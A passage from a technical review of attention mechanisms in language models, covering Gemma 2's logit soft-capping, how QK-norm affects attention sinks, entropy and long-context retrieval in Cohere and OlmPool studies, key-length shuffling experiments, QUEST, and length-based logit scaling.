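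No published study appears to compare the attention heads of matched models trained with and without soft-capping. Soft-capping can keep a small model stable at high learning rates, and it made no clear difference to perplexity at a normal learning rate. We don't know whether it changes which heads form or what they do.

### Running Gemma 2 without its attention cap

For a time, many people ran Gemma 2 without the attention cap it was trained with, which provides another source of evidence. FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, works through the logits in small blocks and never stores the full grid, so developers have to build any change to the logits into its code. Common versions did not support soft-capping when Google released Gemma 2.

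In the June 2024 version of *Gemma 2*, the developers wrote that they had removed the attention cap from two widely used software libraries, Hugging Face's transformers and vLLM. They had tested the models with and without the cap and found the quality of the generated text "minimally impacted" on most evaluations. They published no figures and warned that performance on some tasks might suffer slightly. The August version of the report omits this passage.

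Users of the largest model had more trouble. Hugging Face restored the cap in its plain, slower "eager" implementation with the release note *Make sure we have attention softcapping for "eager" GEMMA2 model*. According to the note, the cap had been removed by mistake, and experiments showed it to be "a must", mostly for the 27-billion-parameter model. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, Hugging Face's lysandre made the slower code the default for that model and blamed most of the problems with Gemma 2 on the faster code. This change alone doesn't show that the missing cap was at fault, because fast and slow code can differ in other ways.

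Neither Google nor Hugging Face gave scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. Both accounts may be right if removing the cap harms the largest model more, since Google did not break down its result by model size.

Fast attention code later added support for the cap. *CPU/CUDA* (JohannesGaessler, 2024) brought FlashAttention support for Gemma 2, including the cap, to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Researchers who measure attention in Gemma 2 should still check that the cap is active in the software they use. Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation lists the attention cap and the final cap as separate settings.

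### What a small effect does and doesn't imply

Removing the cap may make little difference because few of the trained model's logits reach it. But removing it also makes little difference when one logit is far above the rest, since that logit's token gets nearly all the weight either way, so a small effect doesn't show that few logits reach the cap.

| Two raw logits | Weights with a cap of 50 | Weights without the cap |
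|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 100 and 20 | more than 0.999 and almost 0 | more than 0.999 and almost 0 |
| 80 and 75 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

Only the last pair changes much. A small effect from removing the cap is therefore evidence that few important heads have several large logits close together, but it is weaker evidence against large logits in general. If the 27-billion-parameter model has more heads like the one in the last row, removing the cap would make them much sharper than they were during training, which could explain why the model needed the cap. Measuring the raw logits in the released models would show whether it has more of these heads.

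Text quality is also an insensitive measure of changes in attention. The Gemma 2 developers reduced the local attention window of the 9-billion-parameter model from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens after training. This prevented half of the layers from attending to three quarters of the tokens they could previously reach, yet perplexity rose only from 1.63 to 1.64. Removing the cap could in principle change heads a good deal without noticeably changing the evaluation results.

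The test also can't show how the cap affected training, because it starts from weights that developed with the cap in place. Suppose some logits rose above 50 early in training and later fell. The cap would have weakened their gradients then and could have changed how those heads developed, but removing it from the finished model would have no effect. If instead the raw logits never went above 10, the cap would have changed training very little, because its slope is at least 0.96 in that range. A record of the largest raw logits throughout training would help distinguish these cases. To find out which heads would have formed without the cap, someone would have to train a matched model without it.

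### The final cap can make heads look different

The final cap can distort comparisons of what heads do, even though it doesn't act on attention, because researchers often measure a head's effect by how much the final logits change. In activation patching, a common method, researchers run a model on one input, replace part of its internal state with that from another input, and measure how the output changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyse these effects with first-order estimates, which assume that the output changes in proportion to the change in the internal state. They report that when a task has two possible answers and the final logits are uncapped, the direction in which changing the last internal state most affects the output is almost exactly the same for every pair of inputs.

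Gemma 2's final cap can break this regularity because its slope depends on the size of each raw logit. A small increase in the raw logit raises the capped logit by 0.42 times as much at a raw logit of 30, 0.22 times as much at 42, and 0.07 times as much at 60. A straight-line estimate becomes unreliable when the slope changes this quickly, so its error in Gemma 2 depends partly on how large the raw final logits are.

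Because of the same curve, someone comparing heads between Gemma 2 and an uncapped model could misjudge their effects. Suppose that in each model, removing a certain head lowers the raw logit of the right answer from 42 to 37. In the uncapped model, the final logit also drops by 5. In Gemma 2, it falls from 26.6 to 25.3, so the head appears to have only a quarter of the effect, even though it contributed the same amount to the raw logit.

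The final cap also makes predictions depend on shifts shared by all the logits, which have no effect on the predicted probabilities in an uncapped model. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) varied the final cap and the optimiser of the output layer in runs modelled on Gemma 3 1B, with no attention cap. Without the final cap, the raw final logits grew substantially more when AdamW trained the output layer than with some alternative optimisers. Most of this growth was a shift shared by the whole vocabulary. With a cap of 30, two words with raw logits of 12 and 10 would get probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, but if both logits rose by 30, the probabilities would be 0.61 and 0.39.

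The raw final logits are the better measure for comparing what heads contribute in Gemma 2 and another model, because a difference measured with capped logits could come entirely from the final cap. The capped logits are the right choice for measuring how much a head changes Gemma 2's actual predictions.

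## Where does attention go in models trained with and without QK-norm?

The OLMo 2, Marin and IMU-1 teams recorded losses and gradients, which don't show where their models' heads attend. Two other groups measured this directly in matched runs. The language model company Cohere compared a model with QK-norm to one without it, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made the same comparison across a pool of 26 models. Both groups wanted to know why some models handle long texts badly. Limits on the logits should also matter most in long texts, because a relevant token has to compete with many more irrelevant ones.

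### Cohere's matched models

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, trained three 8-billion-parameter models on 750 billion tokens each. The standard model used RoPE and no QK-norm. The second was the same except that it applied LayerNorm to each head's queries and keys before the RoPE rotation. The third had no QK-norm and no positional embedding, a design called NoPE. They then fine-tuned all three on a mixture of examples with 8,192 and 65,536 tokens.

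They tested long-context retrieval by hiding a sentence (the "needle") in a long document and asking the model about it. They ran each combination of document length and needle depth 16 times with different text. The table also gives results on two short-context benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending).

| | Standard | QK-norm | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
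| MMLU | 48.55 | 48.21 | 47.61 |
| HellaSwag | 73.74 | 73.68 | 72.16 |
| Needle score at 65,536 tokens, out of 10 | 9.82 | 7.93 | 9.03 |

The standard and QK-norm models perform almost identically except on the needle test, where the QK-norm model does clearly worse. It also does worse than the NoPE model, even though the NoPE model has a higher loss. But Yang and colleagues report only one training run per design. The 16 repetitions average out differences between test documents, but they don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs of the same design.

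### Which tokens received the attention

Yang and colleagues then measured attention mass in the same kind of test, with the needle about halfway through the document. They divided the input into four segments: the first 10 tokens, the needle, the rest of the document, and the question with its completion. For the query tokens in the last segment, they added up the attention weights on each segment and averaged the totals over all heads, layers and test samples.

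| Input length | Model | First 10 tokens | Needle | Rest of document | Question and completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Standard | 38.6% | 3.28% | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| 8,000 | QK-norm | 2.4% | 1.73% | 80.2% | 15.7% |
| 32,000 | Standard | 35.4% | 2.01% | 43.4% | 19.2% |
| 32,000 | QK-norm | 0.6% | 0.56% | 85.2% | 13.6% |
| 128,000 | Standard | 34.6% | 0.10% | 47.5% | 17.8% |
| 128,000 | QK-norm | 0.1% | 0.04% | 89.9% | 9.9% |

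The largest difference is in the attention sink. The standard model puts more than a third of its attention on the first 10 tokens, while the QK-norm model puts almost none there. The QK-norm model puts that weight on irrelevant parts of the document instead, and gives the needle even less attention than the standard model does.

The QK-norm model is also less selective among the remaining tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the rest of the document receives 12 times as much attention as the needle in the standard model and 46 times as much in the QK-norm model. At 32,000 tokens, the ratios are 22 and 152.

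The early tokens still attract some extra attention under QK-norm. Ten tokens make up 0.125% of an 8,000-token input, so their 2.4% of the attention is about 19 times an equal share. At 32,000 tokens, it is about 20 times. We would expect this near-constant factor if the gap between the logits of the early tokens and the others stayed the same as the input grew. Making the input four times as long would then divide the early tokens' weight by about four, from 2.42% to 0.61%, which is close to the measured 0.64%.

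In the standard model, the sink's share of attention barely shrinks as the input grows. One possible reason is that about a third of the heads give the sink nearly all their weight. If the sink's logit were 20 higher than every other token's, it would keep 99.97% of a head's attention even among 128,000 tokens. Headwise QK-norm with a gain of one allows a gap that large only if the sink's key points in almost the same direction as the query and the other keys point in almost the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues don't report the logits or the learned gains, so this explanation is untested.

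The results at 128,000 tokens need more caution because that length is about twice the longest input used in fine-tuning. The NoPE model has no QK-norm, but its sink also shrank, from 28.1% at 32,000 tokens to 8.5% at 128,000.

Attention to the needle only roughly predicts retrieval. The NoPE model gave the needle more attention than the standard model at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens (4.54% against 3.28% at 8,000), yet its retrieval score at 65,536 tokens was lower. Yang and colleagues point to its weaker general ability as an explanation. Retrieval also depends on what later layers do with the information, which attention weights don't measure.

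### How much flatter was the attention?

Yang and colleagues argue that QK-norm removes information about vector length from the dot product, which brings the logits closer together and flattens the attention weights. The needle then stands out less from the irrelevant text. To support this, they plot the average attention along the document in an appendix and give its entropy:

| Input length | Standard | QK-norm | Highest possible, in bits |
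|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.02 | 10.71 | 12.97 |
| 32,000 | 6.95 | 12.46 | 14.97 |
| 128,000 | 7.62 | 14.14 | 16.97 |

These entropies must be in bits (base-2 logarithms), because with natural logarithms the entropy over 8,000 tokens can't exceed 8.99. At 8,000 tokens, they correspond to about 65 tokens with substantial weight in the standard model and 1,700 in the QK-norm model.

The difference is very large, but part of it may simply reflect the sink. If one token receives a share $s$ of the attention, the total entropy is

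$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that the published values include the first 10 tokens and that one of those tokens holds nearly all their weight. At 8,000 tokens, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is then about 8.2 bits in the standard model and 10.8 bits in the QK-norm model. The gap falls from 4.7 bits to 2.6, so the sink would account for nearly half of it. The remaining attention would still be flatter with QK-norm.

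A second complication is that Yang and colleagues label these values as the entropy of the "aggregated attention distribution", which suggests that they averaged the weights before computing the entropy. If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B, each head has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of one bit. The higher values with QK-norm could therefore mean that individual heads spread their attention more widely, that heads differ more in where they attend, or both.

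The plots also show a stronger bias toward recent tokens in the QK-norm model, even though it attends less to the question and completion. Both can be true because the plots leave out the last 3% of the input, so the bias is probably toward the part of the document just before the question.

### What averages over heads can hide

The models have 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. The standard model would average 3.28% on the needle if about 34 heads attended only to the needle and the rest gave it no attention, or if every head gave it 3.28%. The QK-norm model's average of 1.73% could likewise mean that it has about half as many retrieval heads, which would be a change in which heads form. It could also mean that it has just as many and each attends to the needle about half as strongly, which could be a change in sharpness alone.

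Another model from the same study shows how misleading an average can be. Yang and colleagues alternated NoPE layers with RoPE layers, without QK-norm. At 32,000 tokens, the two kinds of layer behaved very differently:

| Layers | First 10 tokens | Needle |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE layers | 32.8% | 7.65% |
| RoPE layers | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Average of both | 16.6% | 3.85% |

The average sink is moderate because half of the layers have a strong sink and do the retrieval, while the other half have practically no sink and don't do retrieval. This model scored 8.04 on the needle test at 128,000 tokens, compared with 7.40 for the standard model. A layer can therefore have practically no sink without making the model worse at retrieval, at least if other layers do the retrieval. Separate figures for each layer of the QK-norm model would show whether its retrieval is also concentrated in the layers with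 a strong sink.

Cohere used these results when it designed its next architecture. It started from its earlier model, Command R+, and removed QK-norm, citing the "poorly shaped attention patterns" of QK-norm. The lower needle score is a good practical reason for that choice, but nobody changed the attention patterns alone to test whether retrieval recovered.

### OlmPool separates QK-norm from norm placement

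OlmPool allows the same comparison in more than one architecture. After pretraining each model on 140 billion tokens, Bertsch and colleagues increased the RoPE base and trained it for another 10 billion tokens, on sequences of up to 64K tokens. (K here stands for 1,024.)

The main measure is HELMET, a set of long-context tests that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples in the input. At 32K tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Replacing Olmo 3's QK-norm and sublayer output normalisation with ordinary normalisation of sublayer inputs (prenorm) raised the score by 6 points. Making the opposite change to Llama 3's design lowered it by 3.8 points.

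Each of these comparisons changes both QK-norm and the position of the other normalisation layers. Bertsch and colleagues also trained intermediate models, which help separate the effects of the two changes. In the Olmo design, three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and every query head has its own key head. In the Llama design, all layers can attend to the whole input, but 32 query heads share 8 key heads.

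| Sublayer normalisation | QK-norm | Olmo design, HELMET at 32K | Llama design, HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | None | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Inputs | Layerwise | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Outputs | Layerwise | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Outputs | Headwise | 46.9 | not reported |

In the Olmo design, adding QK-norm alone lowers the score by 7.4 points, and then moving the other normalisation recovers 1.2. In the Llama design, adding QK-norm alone lowers the score by only 1.0 point, and then moving the other normalisation lowers it by another 2.9. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that QK-norm accounts for the vast majority of the difference, but at this length their scores support that only for the Olmo design.

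Most of these effects are too small to distinguish from chance. The pool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights, and the two models in a pair differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 or 4.5 points at 32K. Only the 7.4-point drop is larger than all four of these differences.

The models in each column of the table share their initial weights as far as possible, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty. Bertsch and colleagues also tried training some layers with 8-bit numbers, which they don't think has a consistent effect. With the same initial weights, this raised one model's score by 3.9 points and lowered another's by 0.8. A small change early in training can apparently alter the rest of the run. The training code also skips updates with unusually large gradients, so some models miss a few batches that others learn from.

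### The cost of QK-norm grows with length

The scores at other lengths are stronger evidence against QK-norm. The next table compares only models with normalised inputs, so layerwise QK-norm is the only intended difference within each pair.

| Input length | Olmo design without QK-norm | With QK-norm | Change | Llama design without QK-norm | With QK-norm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 59.6 | 57.2 | −2.4 | 57.8 | 59.4 | +1.6 |
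| 16K | 57.4 | 51.5 | −5.9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | +1.0 |
| 32K | 53.7 | 46.3 | −7.4 | 52.4 | 51.4 | −1.0 |
| 64K | 47.8 | 39.1 | −8.7 | 48.4 | 42.4 | −6.0 |

In both designs, the effect of QK-norm gets steadily worse as the input gets longer. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, it lowered scores at 64K by 7.8 points in the Olmo design and 5.3 in the Llama design. We would expect this if QK-norm makes it harder for one token to stand out among many. But the scores at different lengths come from the same two pairs of models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

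These long-context drawbacks would be easy to miss in an ordinary ablation. Across the pool, the final pretraining loss explained only 29% of the variation in later HELMET scores ($R^2 = 0.29$), and the average of 16 short-context benchmarks explained 17%. Cohere's two models also had nearly equal losses. Developers who chose QK-norm because it slightly lowered the loss therefore had little information about how it would affect performance on long texts.

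The comparison of headwise and layerwise QK-norm is harder to interpret. Bertsch and colleagues call headwise QK-norm slightly worse because it scored 46.9 in the Olmo design, while layerwise scored 47.5. But at 64K, the same headwise model scored higher than the layerwise one on both HELMET (43.4 vs. 41.1) and RULER (55.8 vs. 48.4).

A second pair of models, which combine local attention with shared key heads, suggests the opposite. The headwise model scored 29.9 at 32K, the lowest in the pool, while a layerwise model with an otherwise identical design scored 42.7. Their initial weights also differ, but the 12.8-point gap is almost three times the largest gap between initialisations.

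The headwise form removes more information about key length, so if that loss were the main problem, headwise models should do worse fairly consistently. They do worse in only one of the two pairs. Headwise QK-norm may be harmful mainly when heads share keys, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish this.

Combinations of features also matter in the rest of the pool. Local attention lowered scores by only about 1 point when each query head had its own keys, but by about 9 points when heads shared them. The best predictor of a model's HELMET score, explaining 67% of the variation, was how many of four features it had: QK-norm, shared keys, local attention and a short pretraining context. A single figure for how much QK-norm lowers scores would therefore be misleading.

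### Does more training close the gap?

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether more long-context training would remove the differences. They trained separate versions of the Llama 3 design, the Olmo 3 design and the worst design in the pool on 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens of long documents. All three improved with more training, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. The worst design did less well after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

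The Llama and Olmo designs and the best model in the pool ranked in the same order when the context was extended with another method, YaRN, but the gaps were smaller and all the scores were lower.

These tests show that the designs as a whole keep their ranking. They don't isolate QK-norm, because the Llama and Olmo designs also differ in local attention, shared keys and where they apply the other normalisation.

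The longest test is even less informative about QK-norm, because both of its models use it. Bertsch and colleagues pretrained an Olmo-like model and the worst design on up to 2 trillion tokens, and extended the context at 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The gap between the two models stayed fairly consistent from 140 billion tokens onwards, but Olmo 3 uses layerwise QK-norm and the worst design uses headwise QK-norm. It is therefore unknown whether the difference between models with and without QK-norm persists at 2 trillion tokens. Cohere's comparison, at 750 billion tokens, is the best evidence that it lasts beyond a short run.

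### Sinks in OlmPool

Bertsch and colleagues measured where the models attend on 100 long documents, including books, government reports and legal texts. They defined the sink as the first 100 tokens that a head can attend to, ten times as many as in the Cohere study, so the percentages from the two studies aren't comparable.

Models without QK-norm again had stronger sinks. The result is more convincing because it recurs in a second group's models, with different training data and both forms of QK-norm. Models with stronger sinks also tended to do better on long texts ($R^2 = 0.38$). Bertsch and colleagues suggest that sinks absorb attention that a head doesn't need, which would keep the head from mixing in irrelevant values.

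Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, presents these attention patterns as part of the reason for the performance differences. The correlation can't establish this because QK-norm both weakens sinks and lowers long-context scores, so sink strength and scores would be correlated across the pool even if sinks had no effect on the scores.

In OlmPool, models with more gradient spikes during training did slightly better on long texts ($R^2 = 0.22$). The spikes are unlikely to have caused the improvement, and Bertsch and colleagues explain the correlation by QK-norm, which reduces both gradient spikes and long-context performance. The same explanation could apply to sinks.

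The models with local attention are another reason for doubt. Without QK-norm, they had weaker sinks in their full-attention layers than models with full attention throughout, yet the best of them scored 53.7 at 32K, slightly above the Llama design's 52.4. A better test would compare sinks and scores among models that all lack QK-norm, or add an artificial sink to a QK-norm model and see whether its scores improve.

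### Needle attention and retrieval heads in OlmPool

Bertsch and colleagues also inserted needles into their documents and measured attention to them at two stages. When the models had just finished reading the input, every model with QK-norm put less attention on the needle than the models without it, which agrees with Cohere's result. But across the pool, attention to the needle correlated at most slightly with benchmark scores, so it probably explains little of the difference in performance.

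The second measurement comes closer to identifying which heads do the retrieval. Bertsch and colleagues gave each head a retrieval score based on how much it attended to the needle while the model generated its answer. They found little difference between models with and without QK-norm, but the scores were very low in all the models. They suggest that the models may be too weak for this method to identify retrieval heads reliably, or that another mechanism governs long-context ability this early in training.

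The similar scores are therefore not evidence that QK-norm leaves retrieval heads unchanged. The method also uses only examples in which the model reproduced the needle correctly. If QK-norm makes retrieval fail more often, the comparison excludes those failures, and the remaining examples could look much the same in both groups.

### Does QK-norm raise or lower attention entropy?

Cohere's figures show higher entropy with QK-norm, but OlmPool may show the opposite. In April 2026, Bertsch and colleagues contradicted themselves. In a heading, they described high entropy as a good sign and wrote that QK-norm dampens it, but in the text below they agreed with Yang and colleagues that QK-norm raises entropy. In August, they removed the sentence agreeing with Yang and colleagues and changed the heading to state that QK-norm "reduces both" entropy and sinks.

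Their plot of entropy against sink strength separates the models with QK-norm from those without it, but the caption doesn't identify which group has higher entropy, and the text gives no values. The revision suggests that the QK-norm models have lower entropy. This reading also fits the rest of the heading better, because QK-norm models did worse on long texts, and high entropy could hardly be a good sign across the pool if QK-norm raised it. The earlier statement in this discussion that OlmPool's QK-norm models had higher entropy relied on the April wording and now looks doubtful.

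A model can have both stronger sinks and higher entropy. A sink concentrates some attention on a few tokens, but entropy also depends on how widely the head spreads the rest. If one head puts 20% of its weight on a sink and spreads the other 80% evenly over 10,000 tokens, its entropy is 7.9 nats. A head with no sink that spreads all its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9 nats. QK-norm models could have weak sinks and low entropy if their heads concentrate on nearby text.

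The two studies also measured different things. Bertsch and colleagues computed the entropy of individual heads on ordinary documents, while Yang and colleagues apparently averaged the attention weights across heads before computing entropy and used inputs that ended with a question about a needle. If each head in a QK-norm model attends to a small but different part of the text, the entropy of individual heads can be low while the entropy of their average is high. OlmPool's checkpoints are public, so researchers could compute both kinds of entropy on the same models and inputs, with and without the sink tokens.

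## Can a change of temperature explain the differences?

Cohere's model with QK-norm gave less attention to the first tokens and to the needle than its counterpart without QK-norm, and its average attention was much flatter. If QK-norm only flattens attention, dividing the logits by a suitable temperature, chosen for each head or each query, should remove these differences. It also shouldn't matter which token has the longer key, because a key's length affects only its own token's logit, while a temperature changes all of a query's logits by the same factor.

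A QK-norm model can already learn one temperature per head if each head has its own gain. If a head attended too broadly for its training texts, training would tend to increase the gain because that would lower the loss. A temperature explanation is more plausible where the gain can't help, such as when one query needs sharper attention than another in the same head, or when a text is much longer than those in training.

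### Nearly equal losses in matched runs

Tao and colleagues include their own method, QK-MAP, in their matched runs. It passes the attention layer's input through learned sine and cosine functions before computing queries and keys. Pairing each sine with its cosine gives the resulting vector a fixed length, which limits the logits without normalising the queries and keys.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss, standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
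|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK-norm starts with an advantage of 0.09 over standard attention, but the advantage disappears by 760 million parameters. Neither method clearly wins on average accuracy across eight benchmarks either. QK-norm is ahead at three model sizes and standard attention at two, including the largest, where it scores 55.9% against 55.5%.

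The losses may converge because of differences in training rather than model size. The 7-billion-parameter models trained for ten times as many steps as the smallest ones, at half the peak learning rate. If QK-norm mainly speeds up early training or helps at high learning rates, these differences would also shrink its advantage. Even the largest models were trained on only 20 billion tokens, a seventh of what Bertsch and colleagues used before extending the context.

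We would expect nearly equal losses if QK-norm changed only sharpness, but such losses don't rule out a change of mechanism. Cohere's two models also had almost the same loss, even though they attended very differently.

### Shuffling the key lengths

Tao and colleagues tested the second prediction by giving tokens the wrong key lengths. They ran their 190-million-parameter models on 128 passages of web text, each 512 tokens long. In every layer, just before the dot product, they kept the direction of each key but replaced its length with that of the key at the same position in another passage:

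$$\tilde{k}_{b,t} = \|k_{\pi_t(b),t}\| \, \frac{k_{b,t}}{\|k_{b,t}\|}$$

Here $b$ is the passage, $t$ is the position and $\pi_t(b)$ is a passage picked at random from the same batch. Suppose the key for "Paris" has length 12 and the key at the same position in the other passage, for "the", has length 5. The key for "Paris" then keeps its direction but shrinks to length 5.

The shuffle keeps the same set of key lengths at each position and changes only which token has which length. If the first token acts as a sink because keys at that position have an unusual length, its key will still have an unusual length after the shuffle. Any rise in loss therefore comes from losing information about particular tokens, not about position.

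They shuffled query lengths in the same way. They also repeated both shuffles with a separate length for each head, instead of one length for the long vector that covers all heads. The table gives the rise in loss:

| Lengths shuffled | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, all heads together | 0.017 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Keys, all heads together | 0.188 | 0.00012 | 0.194 |
| Queries, each head separately | 0.176 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
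| Keys, each head separately | 0.769 | 0.628 | 0.330 |

The standard model clearly relies on key length, since the rise of 0.188 in the loss raises perplexity by about 21%. It relies much less on query length, although query length sets the temperature of each query. QK-norm therefore removes differences in key length that this model used and that a temperature can't supply.

The QK-norm model's rise of 0.00012 is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.00009 to 0.00033). This follows almost directly from the formula, because layerwise QK-norm gives all the keys in a layer nearly the same total length, so shuffling those lengths changes almost nothing. The result confirms that the model can't use total key length, but it doesn't show what the model learned to do instead.

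The last row is more informative because it shuffles the lengths that layerwise QK-norm leaves free to vary between heads. This raises the QK-norm model's loss by 0.628, about 82% of the rise in the standard model, so this QK-norm model still depends heavily on key length within its heads. Tao and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 0.188 and 0.00012, which makes the two models look more different than they are. In a headwise model like Qwen 3 or Gemma 3, normalisation would also fix the lengths within each head, so we should expect almost no rise in any row.

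The 0.188 figure measures the damage the shuffle does to a network that learned to rely on key length. A network trained with QK-norm can adapt from the start, so the figure does not measure the effect of training with QK-norm. At this size, the QK-norm model had a lower validation loss than the standard model, 4.10 against 4.19. It may have learned to mark important tokens by the direction of their keys, or total key length may have been one of several equally good ways to store the information. One could test this by checking whether the tokens with unusually long keys in the standard model also receive unusually high attention in the QK-norm model.

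It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models or longer training. The models in the shuffling test had trained for fewer than 1,000 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter network has more layers that could compute a substitute for key length.

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, but this result doesn't settle whether key length is useful, as its inventors suggest it does. QK-MAP also adds a nonlinear step before the queries and keys, which could lower the loss for reasons unrelated to length. And because the input to the attention layer has already passed through RMSNorm, its overall length varies little, so QK-MAP has little variation to preserve.

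### Attention in the 7-billion-parameter models

Tao and colleagues then measured attention in their largest models. They inserted one or more needles into distracting text. Prompts in the one-needle test were 32 to 600 tokens long. For the last token of the question, they calculated how strongly attention to the needles stood out from attention to the distracting text, and averaged this over all layers.

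| Prompts | Standard | QK-norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 0.272 | 0.238 | −12.5% |
| Two needles | 0.352 | 0.318 | −9.7% |
| Three needles | 0.418 | 0.415 | −0.7% |
| Several kinds of task | 0.342 | 0.290 | −15.2% |

The needles stand out less with QK-norm, as they did in Cohere's models. Flatter attention would have this effect, but so would losing the ability to mark the needle with a long key, so the direction of the difference doesn't favour either explanation. A simple temperature change doesn't easily explain the near tie with three needles, because flattening every head should lower the contrast in all four sets. However, with only one trained model per design, a gap of 10% or its absence could be due to chance.

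Their measurements of attention on the first token also disagree with the earlier studies. The next table gives the share of attention on that token, averaged over eleven kinds of text and over all layers, heads and query positions. The last column gives the share the token would get if every query spread its attention evenly. This share is high for short texts because early queries can attend to only a few tokens.

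| Text length | Standard | QK-norm | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22.53% | 21.11% | 12.68% |
| 64 | 14.84% | 14.31% | 7.41% |
| 128 | 9.59% | 9.73% | 4.24% |
| 256 | 6.12% | 6.52% | 2.39% |
| 512 | 3.85% | 4.21% | 1.33% |

QK-norm lowers attention to the first token in texts of 32 and 64 tokens but raises it in longer ones. At 512 tokens, it raises this attention in ten of the eleven kinds of text. We estimate from the last two rows that queries at positions 257 to 512 give the first token about 1.6% of their attention in the standard model and 1.9% in the QK-norm model. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get 0.3%.

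In the longer texts, QK-norm moves the first token's share of attention away from the even level, whereas simple flattening should move it towards that level at every length. Cohere and Ai2 both found weaker sinks with QK-norm, and Ai2 found this with layerwise models too, so the form of QK-norm probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A likelier reason is that strong sinks had not yet formed, since a standard model that puts 1.6% of its attention on the first token has hardly any sink for QK-norm to weaken.

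### Normalising the keys but not the queries

QUEST, the method of Govindarajan and colleagues, normalises only the keys, so it is much like headwise QK-norm with a separate learned temperature for each query. If using the same temperature for every query limits QK-norm, QUEST should perform better.

Govindarajan and colleagues also trained their smallest image model with only the query lengths fixed, so their results cover all four combinations of free and fixed query and key lengths. The table gives the average ImageNet accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.16 points. The version with both lengths fixed also has one learned scale per head.

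| | Key lengths free | Key lengths fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Query lengths free | 72.65% | 73.36% |
| Query lengths fixed | 72.73% | 72.49% |

Fixing only the query lengths makes no clear difference, so this model doesn't need a separate temperature for each query as long as key lengths can vary. When key lengths are fixed, letting query lengths vary adds 0.87 points, which supports a temperature explanation for the weakness of full QK-norm in this model. But QUEST, which fixes only the key lengths, also beats standard attention, so ranking tokens by key length seems to have hurt slightly here. Govindarajan and colleagues suggest that a token with a very long key draws attention away from other useful tokens for many queries at once.

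QUEST was also stable without normalising the queries. With standard attention, a larger image model, ViT-Base, crashed after about 20,000 steps, following a rapid rise in its largest logits. Models with QUEST or QK-norm trained without trouble. Govindarajan and colleagues argue that normalising either the queries or the keys is enough to stop them from speeding up each other's growth. In the QUEST model, query lengths and the largest logits stayed steady throughout training, although the formula does not limit query length.

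After 100 epochs, ViT-Base reached 79.7% with QUEST and 79.0% with QK-norm, and ViT-Large reached 74.9% with QUEST and 72.5% with QK-norm. These gaps probably overstate the value of letting query lengths vary, because these QK-norm models share per-channel gains across heads, and in the smallest model that version did worse than one learned scale per head.

The results for language models conflict. Govindarajan and colleagues trained a model with 90 million parameters on Wikipedia text and found the lowest test perplexity with QUEST:

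| Lengths fixed | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (standard) | 28.85 |
| Queries only | 28.69 |
| Queries and keys (QK-norm) | 28.62 |
| Keys only (QUEST) | 28.48 |

When Tao and colleagues trained QUEST at 190 million parameters, its perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text was 116.1, worse than QK-norm's 111.8 but better than standard attention's 122.8. One possible reason for the reversal is that their QK-norm was layerwise, so key lengths could vary within heads, whereas QUEST as originally defined fixes them in every head. The shuffling experiment showed how much the layerwise model relied on that variation. If this is the reason, QUEST lost more by fixing key lengths than it gained from a separate temperature for each query.

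### Scaling the logits with text length

Other researchers change the temperature itself, usually by multiplying the logits by a number that grows with the length of the text. The best-known rule makes this number proportional to the logarithm of the length. In the earlier example of a head with a gain of one, a target with a logit of 6.8 received 46% of the attention among 1,024 tokens but only 2.6% among 32,768. The logarithm of 32,768 is 1.5 times that of 1,024, so we multiply the logits by 1.5. This raises the target's logit to 10.2 and returns its share to about 45%.

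*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the logarithm. In the paper's simplified model, a multiplier that grows more slowly makes all the tokens' vectors collapse onto one direction, while one that grows faster leaves each token attending only to itself. But *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) shows that the required growth depends on how close the competing keys are to the query, so the logarithm isn't always right. If one rule fails to repair a QK-norm model, a different rule might still work.

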